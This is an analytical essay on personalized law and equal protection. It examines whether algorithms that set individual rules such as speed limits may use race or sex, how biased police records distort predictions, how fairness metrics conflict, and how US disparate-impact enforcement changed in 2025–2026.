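Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, explain why extra inputs do not solve the problem. A medical tool might make predictions about a patient by finding patients in its records with a similar age, height and weight. If its designers add the patient's height and weight in every earlier year of life, the tool has more information about the patient but finds fewer similar patients, so it has less evidence for its prediction.

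Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow 1,048,576 combinations, so many people will have a combination that appears nowhere else in the records. For them, the algorithm has to rely on data from people who share only some of their traits. Its designers partly decide how it does this, and Gillis notes that their choices can produce different legal rules for the same person.

Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited records. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a college that predicts how well an applicant will do. The applicant may work harder than similar students did, or find a good tutor. A college that relies on the prediction therefore holds the applicant responsible for how earlier students performed, though adding inputs narrows the comparison to students who are more alike. Cen and Raghavan do not conclude that governments should give up data-driven rules, but they want decision-makers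 to be more certain before they impose greater harm. Under that standard, a slightly lower speed limit would be much easier to defend than a longer prison sentence.

An algorithm can learn how much weight to give sex or race only by comparing groups, such as men with women. When it lowers a man's speed limit because he is a man, it is relying on what other men have done. Other inputs may make his limit more accurate overall, but the adjustment for sex is still a judgment about men as a group.

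### Whether a small weight on race is a classification

Courts have already dealt with racial statistics in estimates about individuals. When someone suffers a lasting injury, a court may use life-expectancy tables to estimate how many years of care the person will need. According to *Valuing Black Lives*, an article on such tables, Judge Jack Weinstein's decision in *McMillan v. City of New York* (2008) made him the first federal judge to reject race-based tables on constitutional grounds. He held that a claimant should not receive a disadvantageous estimate "solely on the basis of a 'racial' classification". A defender of personalized law could point to the word "solely", because an algorithm with hundreds of inputs never relies solely on race.

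The Supreme Court's decisions on university admissions once gave that defense some support. In 2003 the Court ruled on two admissions systems at the University of Michigan. The undergraduate college scored applicants out of 150 points, guaranteed admission at 100, and automatically gave 20 points to members of underrepresented minorities. The Court struck this system down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* because the automatic bonus replaced individual consideration. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, it upheld the law school's system, in which staff read each application as a whole and could count race as a "plus" of no fixed size. Porat and Strahilevitz cited *Grutter* when they suggested that courts might be more comfortable with race as one factor among many.

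It was never clear that *Grutter* would have allowed an algorithm to use race. An algorithm uses many facts about each person, as the law school did, but a simple model gives race a fixed numerical weight, as the college did. A more complex model can let the effect of race vary with the other inputs, which looks more like individual consideration, even though no person reviews each case.

In 2023, two years after the book appeared, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* removed most of this support. Harvard also considered race as one factor among many. The universities in the case argued that race affected few decisions, but also said that their classes would look meaningfully different without it. The Court concluded that race must therefore have been decisive for at least some applicants. It noted a lower court's finding that Harvard's use of race reduced the number of Asian Americans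 admitted by 11.1 percent. It held that universities may never use race as a "negative" or as a stereotype.

This reasoning applies even when race has only a small weight in an algorithm. Suppose that the race input lowers a Black driver's speed limit from twenty-five miles per hour to twenty-four. The driver has received a worse rule because of race, even though the algorithm also uses hundreds of other inputs. The driver must slow down even if, as a state might point out, one driver's limit takes nothing from another driver, whereas applicants for admission compete for limited places.

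The state could still try to justify the classification. The Court said that its precedents had identified only two compelling interests that allow the government to act on the basis of race. One is remedying specific past instances of illegal discrimination, and the other is preventing imminent, serious dangers in prisons, such as a race riot. A state would have to persuade the courts to add road safety to that list and then show that it could not protect the public by measuring driving ability directly, and it seems unlikely to succeed at either.

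The ban on stereotypes also threatens milder uses of race, such as the surname default. That rule would not obviously disadvantage Asian American women, and each could opt out. But it would use race to predict what a woman wants, and the Court objected to the assumption that people of one race think alike. Porat and Strahilevitz might answer that the prediction would come from data rather than an assumption. That distinction is reasonable, but a state that relied on it would be asking the Court to accept a racial generalization because it was accurate.

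One part of the 2023 decision is more favorable to personalized law. The Court allowed universities to consider an applicant's account of how race had affected their life, if they assessed the applicant as an individual, but warned them not to use essays to restore the system it had struck down. Ben-Shahar wants personalized law to favor people who have faced greater hardships. A rule based on hardships a person has actually suffered would be much easier to defend than one that used race as a proxy for hardship.

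### What remains for sex

Sex is a more open question. Porat and Strahilevitz relied on *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), in which the Court upheld a citizenship law that required a formal step to prove the relationship, such as a declaration of paternity, for the foreign-born child of an unmarried American father but not for the child of an unmarried American mother. The Court reasoned that a birth establishes who the mother is but not who the father is. The decision has limited value for personalized law because giving birth is direct evidence of motherhood, while being male is only weak evidence of dangerous driving.

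Clarke argues that every sex classification should trigger heightened scrutiny, as every racial classification does. The Supreme Court later took a narrower view in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), upholding a Tennessee law that bars minors from receiving certain treatments for gender dysphoria. It held that the law classified patients by age and medical use, and that a mere reference to sex does not trigger heightened scrutiny. The decision gives legislatures more room to write laws that mention sex. But a personal speed limit or beer-buying age would probably still face heightened scrutiny, because the algorithm would give different rules to a man and a woman whose data were otherwise identical.

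The chapter's claim that individualized treatment avoids the constitutional problem with using sex is therefore doubtful. A state would have a better defense if it conceded that the algorithm classifies by sex and argued that the classification is justified. Oklahoma lost because its law fit the facts poorly, and a personalized law could fit them much better. To win, a state would need strong evidence that sex improved its predictions even after it had used the best available information about each person.

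### Insurance in Europe

European Union law treats the same question differently in insurance, and Ben-Shahar and Porat modeled their method on motor insurance. A 2004 directive required equal treatment of men and women in insurance, but let member states allow different premiums where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer group, Test-Achats, challenged the exception. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, effective December 21, 2012, because an exception with no time limit would defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment.

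The ruling barred insurers from giving sex even a small weight. Motor insurers had long used sex as one input among many, along with age, driving history and type of car. They must now charge a young man the same as a woman who matches him in every other respect. The ruling concerns insurance and does not decide whether a European government could use sex to set a speed limit, but it rejects the idea that accurate statistics are enough to justify using sex.

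American employment law has a similar rule. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had required women to pay about 15 percent more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but still found the practice unlawful, since many women do not live longer than the average man. The Court relied on a statute that protects individual employees, and the employer had used sex as a crude category, so the case does not settle whether the Constitution would allow an algorithm that uses sex as one of many inputs.

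In guidelines issued after the ruling, the European Commission said that European insurers could keep using factors that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, as long as those factors affect the risk in their own right. Men may therefore still pay more on average if they tend to buy cars with larger engines.

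## Biased data, unequal effects and the critics' replies

Ben-Shahar and Porat accept that a personalized speed limit can burden one racial group more than another even if the algorithm that sets it has no information about race. In the University of Chicago podcast, Ben-Shahar says the records that would be used to train such an algorithm are "full of biases and prejudices" because they come from a society that treated people unjustly. His example is predicting who will reoffend from the records of police forces that targeted people of color. In his Oxford post, he adds that the law must not classify anyone as "more dangerous" merely because of discriminatory policies toward them.

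Ben-Shahar and Porat propose two remedies. One is to measure the unequal effect and correct it. In its abstract, *Personalized Law and Equal Protection* credits algorithms with a "unique advantage" in reducing and even eliminating unintended disparate impact. Ben-Shahar argues that biased judges do not know they are biased and rarely change, whereas engineers can find the fault in a program and fix it because "it's a line of code". He would let officials override the algorithm if they gave reasons, for instance for demanding higher bail than it recommended. The other is to treat people more favorably if they have faced greater hardships.

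Research on bail persuaded Ben-Shahar that the first remedy could work. He says that colleagues at Chicago showed how an algorithm could jail fewer people than judges do, with less reoffending and far fewer Black people behind bars. That is a good reason not to hold algorithms to a standard that officials fail to meet. But researchers can observe whether defendants reoffend before trial only if judges release them. The economists Arnold, Dobbie and Hull note that the missing data can bias an algorithm's predictions and make discrimination harder to measure. Reading the program is not enough to measure discrimination, but they show that it can be done by estimating the average risk of misconduct among all Black and all white defendants, including those whom judges detained.

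### How policing could lower a speed limit

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose two groups of drivers, A and B, have the same habits. Under a uniform limit of thirty miles per hour, the average driver in each group speeds twenty times a year. Police patrol group B's neighborhoods more heavily and record one violation in ten there, compared with one in twenty in group A's. The state then introduces personal limits, lowering a driver's limit by two miles per hour for each violation recorded the previous year. The algorithm has no data on which group a driver belongs to.

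A lower speed limit also makes more driving illegal. Suppose each mile per hour cut from the limit leads to two extra violations a year, because drivers are slow to change their habits.

| Invented averages per driver | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations a year at 30 mph | 20 | 20 |
| Share that police record | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| Recorded violations | 1 | 2 |
| First personal limit | 28 mph | 26 mph |
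| Violations a year under that limit | 24 | 28 |
| Recorded violations | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Second personal limit | 27.6 mph | 24.4 mph |

If nothing else changes, the limits settle at about 27.5 and 23.3 miles per hour. By then, the state's records seem to confirm that group B is more dangerous, since its drivers do break their limits more often. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, describe a similar loop in predictive policing. Software sends officers to places with recorded crime, and the officers then record more crime there. Wu and colleagues report that existing programs can produce the loop even from randomized crime histories.

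A designer who knew how many violations the police missed could have prevented this. One recorded violation in group A and two in group B each correspond to twenty real ones, so the first personal limits should have been equal. Police records alone don't show how many violations were missed, but roadside sensors could count every speeding car, or the state could base limits on crashes instead of tickets. This makes traffic an easier case than crime, where nobody has a full count of offenses.

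### Why deleting race does not solve it

In the 2022 essay on the book, Mayson argues that rules aimed at a social outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, will probably burden racial minorities more when the rules rely on big data, and that Ben-Shahar and Porat do not address this at length. Their equal protection chapter does discuss disparate impact.

Mayson's earlier article, *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), explains why the problem is so persistent by comparing prediction to a mirror. Forecasts are based on the assumption that the future will repeat the past, so inequality in the records reappears in the forecast. The most important choice is what the algorithm predicts. Most tools described as predicting crime actually predict arrest, and in 2017 American police arrested Black people at at least twice the rate for white people in every category except drunk driving, liquor violations and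 drunkenness. The exceptions matter for personalized law because Ben-Shahar's personal age for buying alcohol would presumably draw on records of alcohol-related arrests.

Deleting race would change nothing in the invented example, because the algorithm never had it. Deleting drivers' postcodes would not help either, because the tickets themselves reflect where police patrol. It is also hard to say which inputs a designer should delete. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, in the *California Law Review*, says that the definition of a racial proxy is "far from obvious", even though critics routinely call zip codes, income and arrests proxies.

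Ignoring race can make the result less fair. Mayson, who worked as a public defender in New Orleans, recalls that three past arrests were a serious warning for a white man but meant little for a Black man, because police constantly arrested Black men for trivial reasons. A race-blind algorithm would give the two men the same score and so overstate the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. In the invented example, two tickets point to about forty real violations by a driver in group A and twenty by a driver in group B, but both drivers get a limit of twenty-six. Ben-Shahar and Porat could cite this to defend using race as an input, since here it would make the rule more accurate and help the group that police had targeted.

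Mayson distinguishes this kind of distortion from a real difference between groups. Suppose the city has long neglected street lighting in group B's neighborhoods, so group B's drivers have more crashes. Better data would confirm the difference. Ben-Shahar's principle seems to protect these drivers, because discriminatory policy made their driving more dangerous. But if the state ignored the danger, pedestrians there would bear it. Mayson makes the same point about crime. Most crime takes place within racial groups, so a tool that underestimates risk in one group mainly leaves other members of that group exposed to crime.

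Mayson proposes that the state respond to risk with support instead of restraint where it can. A city could, for example, repair the street lights or pay for better brakes on old cars. Personalized law could use the same risk estimates to decide who should get that help, which seems better than using them to set lower speed limits for people the city had already neglected.

### Two tests with borrowers

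In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) tested how much deleting inputs achieves. They discussed this work at a *University of Chicago Law Review* symposium on personalized law. They started from 1990 mortgage applications in the Boston area. The data covered loan decisions but not defaults, so they simulated the defaults and matched their overall frequency to published estimates. In their model, race had no direct effect on default, though the racial groups differed in other ways.

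They trained an algorithm on 2,000 simulated past clients, with about fifty facts about each, and used it to predict defaults among 2,000 new ones. Predicted risk differed among white, Black and Hispanic applicants, and most of the gap remained when they removed race from the data. When they also removed the ten variables most closely correlated with race, the gap narrowed but did not close. Because the defaults were simulated, the experiment cannot show how large the gap is at real lenders, but it does show that dozens of ordinary facts can together supply the information a designer has deleted. A full-scale personalized law would use far more than fifty facts about each person.

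In their next experiment, which bears on Ben-Shahar's "line of code", Gillis and Spiess drew ten samples from the same population and let an algorithm choose which inputs to use each time. It chose very different inputs from one sample to the next, but the pattern of predictions across racial groups looked much the same in the three samples they plotted. An engineer who blamed the gap between groups on one input in the first program might not find that input in the second, even though the gap would remain. Anyone with access can inspect the code, as Ben-Shahar says, but they may not find out from it why one group fares worse.

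In the 2024 article on personalized law, Gillis found that small changes to the data used to train a credit model changed individual borrowers' risk scores, while the model's overall accuracy stayed stable. A driver's speed limit could similarly fall after a routine update, even if the driver's behavior had not changed. Checking the average limit for each group might not detect this, because one driver's loss can offset another's gain.

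Gillis and Spiess recommend checking for unequal effects on groups by testing a rule's results instead of its inputs. In their "discrimination stress test", modeled on regulators' stress tests for banks, a regulator would apply a lender's finished pricing rule to a hypothetical population before the lender used it on anyone. Only the test population would need to include data on race. The regulator would keep the exact data secret so that lenders could not tailor their rules to pass. A state could test personal speed limits in the same way before any driver received one. This supports Ben-Shahar and Porat's claim that algorithms have an advantage here, since a police force can't be tested on a hypothetical population.

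The test's result depends heavily on which population the regulator chooses. Gillis and Spiess applied the same rule to applicants in Suffolk County, which includes the more urban parts of the Boston area, and to applicants from more rural places. Predictions for the racial groups were quite different in Suffolk County but very similar in the more rural places. A speed-limit rule could likewise pass a statewide test and still treat groups very unequally in one city.

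### Which gap to close

A test also needs a definition of equal treatment, and the plausible definitions conflict. Mayson reports a study by Richard Berk and colleagues that used court data to forecast new arrests for domestic violence. Within twenty-one months, police rearrested 11 percent of the Black defendants and 6 percent of the white ones. The researchers adjusted their algorithm so that a forecast of "no rearrest" was equally reliable for both groups. It then wrongly flagged 24 percent of the Black defendants whom police did not rearrest, but 2 percent of the white ones. It also missed 49 percent of the Black defendants whom police rearrested and 93 percent of the white ones.

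Closing either of those gaps would have made the forecasts less reliable for one group than for the other. When groups differ in how often an event occurs, an imperfect algorithm cannot remove every disparity at once. The claim that algorithms can eliminate disparate impact therefore holds only for a disparity chosen in advance. Ben-Shahar and Porat leave a rule's goals to lawmakers and could leave them this choice too, but that choice would be much harder to explain to voters than the tradeoff between speed and safety.

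Wu and colleagues suggest letting the rate of missed cases differ slightly between groups instead of requiring exact equality. They give the example of a 5 percent difference in predicted reoffending. This tolerance makes a workable model easier to find and can improve its accuracy. Their paper is conceptual, and they do not test the method on real cases. A legislature would still have to decide how much inequality to tolerate.

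### Who would notice

Stremitzer (2024) argues in *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* that uniform rules protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect, while personalization weakens the social enforcement of rights and undercuts legal activism. This might happen with speed limits. If a city imposed a needlessly low limit on everyone, drivers from the majority would complain, and the minority would benefit. If the algorithm gave low limits mainly to group B, the majority would have little reason to care. Drivers in group B would also have thousands of different limits to contest instead of one.

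Ben-Shahar can fairly answer that biased policing is already hard to prove under uniform limits. A stress test could also reveal a pattern that no individual driver would notice. But it requires access to the algorithm and to data on race, so drivers would have to rely on regulators and researchers to detect injustice, and those groups might not look for it.

Stremitzer also fears that personalized law could degenerate into a social credit system, in which a state rewards and punishes people for their behavior. Ben-Shahar says in the podcast that China's system is objectionable because of its goal, obedience to the Communist Party, and not because of its method. But he adds that the situation there "got worse when it became personalized". If so, personalization makes a bad goal more harmful, and Stremitzer has reason to worry about how people would get rid of a bad personalized law. Ben-Shahar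 and Porat (2024) published a sixteen-page article directly after Stremitzer's comment in the same issue of the *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies*.

### Whether a correction by race is discrimination

Suppose a state finds that its algorithm sets limits too low for group B, a racial minority. If it corrects the limits because of race, it may be engaging in disparate treatment. Banks, Charles and colleagues, in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026), think American courts are moving toward that view. Someone who sets out to reduce a racial disparity is considering race, even if the algorithm produced the disparity, or relied on proxies for race, without any person doing so.

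Banks and colleagues rely mainly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates scored higher as a group than Black candidates, and declined to promote anyone. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the candidates who did well. In a concurring opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that disparate-impact law itself puts "a racial thumb on the scales". In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Court sharply limited when the Voting Rights Act can require a state to draw districts with race in mind, and focused on present-day intentional discrimination. Banks and colleagues conclude that courts could extend this reasoning to an employer that retrains a hiring model, or picks a less accurate one, to narrow a racial gap.

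The law is not settled. Banks and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that removing bias from an algorithm in this way does not classify anyone by race. They also note that *Ricci* may be a narrow decision, because New Haven discarded the results after candidates had spent months studying. A state that compared several models before issuing any limits would not take away anything drivers had already earned.

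The legal risk depends largely on how the state makes the correction. If it added four miles per hour to the limit of every driver in group B, it would treat people differently because of race, and after the 2023 admissions ruling a court would probably strike the rule down. If it replaced police tickets with sensor readings for all drivers, it would use no racial data and would probably be safe. The correction needed in Mayson's New Orleans example falls between these, because the same record would count differently depending on a person's race. Ben-Shahar said in the podcast that the Constitution does not allow the law to treat people on the basis of race, which would seem to forbid this correction. Courts would permit it if they accepted the equal protection chapter's defense of race as an input. That defense may therefore matter more for correcting biased data than for making predictions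 more accurate.

### Enforcement since April 2025

A driver in group B would have little recourse if the state did nothing. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a disparate impact does not by itself violate the Equal Protection Clause, so protection has to come from statutes. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by recipients of federal money, including many state agencies. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving tests, the Court ruled that private individuals could not sue under Title VI over disparate impact, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

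On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provision of its Title VI rules in December 2025. In June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel declared federal guidance on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional, though its opinions do not bind courts. A president cannot repeal disparate-impact liability in employment, because Congress wrote it into law in 1991.

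Lending law has changed in the same way. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule that ends disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule's effective date is July 21, 2026, and the bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact when supervising lenders. The accounting firm Wipfli's *Changing disparate impact enforcement creates new compliance challenges for lenders* reports that the federal housing department announced plans in February 2026 to drop its own disparate-impact rule.

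Some protection remains. According to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a lender that adopts a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy for race still commits disparate treatment, and the bureau's rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state law. The law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* describes new state rules in New Jersey and a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender. The settlement arose partly from AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

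The retreat weakens Ben-Shahar and Porat's first remedy without refuting it. Unequal effects are still easier to measure in algorithmic decisions than in human ones. But a state that looks for them now faces less federal pressure to act on what it finds, and more legal risk if it does.

### Favoring people who have faced hardship

The other remedy avoids some of this risk if the algorithm uses hardships that individuals have actually suffered. A state might give anyone who has been homeless more time to cancel a loan, whatever their race. Such a rule would need public support. It would also miss people whose hardships nobody recorded, and it would not correct a speed limit based on distorted ticket records.

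Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, studied attitudes to the related idea of algorithms that favor some groups over others. They ran two experiments with 1,193 participants. The algorithm recommended job applicants for interviews in one experiment and defendants for release on bail in the other. Some participants read that it favored historically marginalized groups when people were otherwise similar, others that it favored privileged groups, and others that it treated all groups equally.

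Participants of every political leaning and racial group approved of equal treatment and condemned algorithms that favored the privileged. They disagreed about algorithms that favored the marginalized. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives thought them as unfair as favoring the privileged. In bail decisions, participants divided by race, with minority participants in favor and members of the dominant racial group against. Telling participants beforehand that hiring or bail decisions had historically been unjust did not change their views of these algorithms.

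Lima and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalized. They asked about preferences given to groups, so a rule based on each person's hardships might divide people less. But lawmakers would still have to decide which hardships count, and people could disagree about that in the same way.
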